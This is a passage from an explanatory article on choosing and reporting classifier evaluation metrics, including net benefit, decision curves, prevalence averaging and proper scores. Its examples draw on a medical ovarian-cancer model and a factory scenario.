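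If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, t is 1/11 and the exchange rate is 1/10. Classifier A, with 160 true positives and 80 false alarms among 10,000 cases, has a net benefit of 0.0160 − 0.0080/10 = 0.0152, the same as catching 152 positives with no false alarms. Classifier B, with 120 true positives and 10 false alarms, has a net benefit of 0.0119. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everybody has 0.02 − 0.98/10 = −0.078, so A is better than using no classifier.

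Net benefit ranks classifiers in the same order as total cost. Classifier A's net benefit is 0.0048 below the maximum, which equals the prevalence of 0.02. Multiplying this shortfall by 10,000 cases and 10 units per miss gives 480 units, the total cost in the earlier table. Net benefit adds a meaningful zero point, since a classifier with a negative value is worse than none.

Net benefit also detects miscalibration that affects the decision. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, so that surgeons would never recommend advanced surgery, even to a woman who almost certainly has cancer. AUROC would stay the same, but net benefit at a threshold of 10% would drop to 0. Net benefit at a single threshold does not reveal errors elsewhere, however. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 where 0.9 is correct, the decision at 10% is the same.

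### When nobody knows the costs

One objection is that teams rarely know how much harm an error does, and the people affected may disagree about it. The clinicians ADNEX's developers consulted gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Using F1 or AUROC doesn't avoid the problem, because each has a built-in trade-off between false positives and false negatives that no one was consulted about.

A team often needs only a range of thresholds that someone might reasonably choose. In decision curve analysis, it calculates net benefit at every threshold in that range. The table shows the net benefit of classifiers A and B, with their labels held fixed, as the net number of true positives per 10,000 cases.

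| Threshold | A miss is as bad as | Classifier A | Classifier B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 false alarms | 156 | 119 | −316 |
| 10% | 9 false alarms | 151 | 119 | −889 |
| 20% | 4 false alarms | 140 | 118 | −2,250 |
| 40% | 1.5 false alarms | 107 | 113 | −6,333 |

A is better at every threshold below 36%, so people who disagree about whether the threshold should be 5% or 20% can still agree on A. Someone who insists on 40% would prefer B but would lose little by accepting A.

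The factory manager doesn't need exact payoffs either. X is better whenever mislabelling a short-lived component costs more than 267 units, and the manager may be sure of that without knowing whether the figure is 400 or 600. If the cost is equally likely to be 200 or 500, the manager can use the average of 350, because the expected gain depends only on the average payoff. X is then still better, by 2.5 units per component. Dyrland and colleagues found that payoffs with errors as large as 20% of the highest payoff still ranked more pairs of classifiers correctly than popular metrics such as F1 and AUROC.

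Comparing two classifiers over a range does not always show which one to choose. If their curves cross in the middle of the range and the difference is large on both sides, the choice depends on whose losses count, which neither more testing nor more metrics can determine.

### Averaging over prevalences

Prevalence may be uncertain as well. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that decision curve analysts have avoided summarising a curve in one number, so they have no overall ranking of classifiers when curves cross. The paper proposes a score that averages performance over a range of plausible prevalences and takes error costs into account.

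Schervish proved that every proper score is an average of error costs over different thresholds. The Brier score is a simple example. If a positive case gets a probability of p, the classifier misses it at every threshold c above p. If each miss costs 2(1 − c), the costs over all thresholds from p to 1 add up to (1 − p)², which is this case's contribution to the Brier score. The Brier score therefore includes thresholds that no doctor would use, such as 95% for cancer surgery.

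Flores, Smith and colleagues keep this structure but average only over conditions that could occur. They use a version of log loss and ask users for a lower and an upper limit, which are easier to choose than the parameters of the weighting curves that Hand and others proposed.

To estimate performance at another prevalence, they reweight the positive and negative test cases and adjust the classifier's probabilities to match. A simplified example, with labels and error rates fixed, shows the effect of averaging over prevalence. Suppose a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, and prevalence could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. At 2%, A's net benefit is 152 per 10,000 cases and B's is 119. At 0.2%, B is slightly ahead, with 11 against 8. If every prevalence in the range is equally likely, A averages 80 and B 65, so A is the better choice unless the team has reason to expect very few positive cases.

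The method also shows how much calibration a deployment needs. With one fixed threshold, each predicted probability only needs to be on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. If prevalence may vary, the predicted probabilities must be accurate across the corresponding range, but errors outside that range still do no harm.

The reweighting assumes that the mix of classes changes but the cases within each class stay similar. That assumption failed in Verma's fake-news audit, where the false positive rate also rose on new topics. Averaging over prevalences on the old topics would not have predicted that rise. The average also depends on the limits of the prevalence range, so a team that sets them after seeing the results can favour one classifier, just as it can by choosing among metrics.

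### Which measures to report

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (final version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They asked whether each measure is proper, as log loss and the Brier score are, and whether it focuses clearly on either purely statistical performance or the value of decisions, including their costs.

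Seventeen measures meet both criteria and fourteen meet one. F1 is the only one that meets neither.

An improper measure, such as accuracy, can favour a wrong model over the correct one. Suppose the threshold for surgery is 10% and a woman's real probability of cancer is 30%. A correct model recommends surgery, and its label of "cancer" is right with probability 0.3. A model that wrongly gives her a probability of 5% recommends against surgery, and its label of "no cancer" is right with probability 0.7. The wrong model therefore has the higher expected accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that all eleven measures based on labels at one threshold are improper at clinically relevant thresholds, unless the threshold is 0.5 or the prevalence.

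They recommend reporting four things:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, separately for people with and without the condition

This is still a list of several metrics, but it is short and each metric has a different purpose. AUROC and the calibration plot help explain why a model does well or badly, but only the measure of clinical utility bears directly on whether doctors should use it. Van Calster and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude from good discrimination and calibration that a model can guide decisions about surgery, and they would not call a model useful on the basis of its AUROC alone, however high. In their test of ADNEX on 894 women, the AUROC was 0.91, but that figure alone would not justify using the model.

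The list does not include a measure of stability, and all four items can come from a single batch of patients. Van Calster and colleagues do distinguish between tests on the original population and external validation, which uses patients from another place, period or setting. A hospital could also repeat the calibration plot and the decision curve each year. If a model's net benefit at the chosen threshold falls below that of treating everyone, or of treating no one, the hospital should stop using it for that decision, even if its AUROC has not changed.
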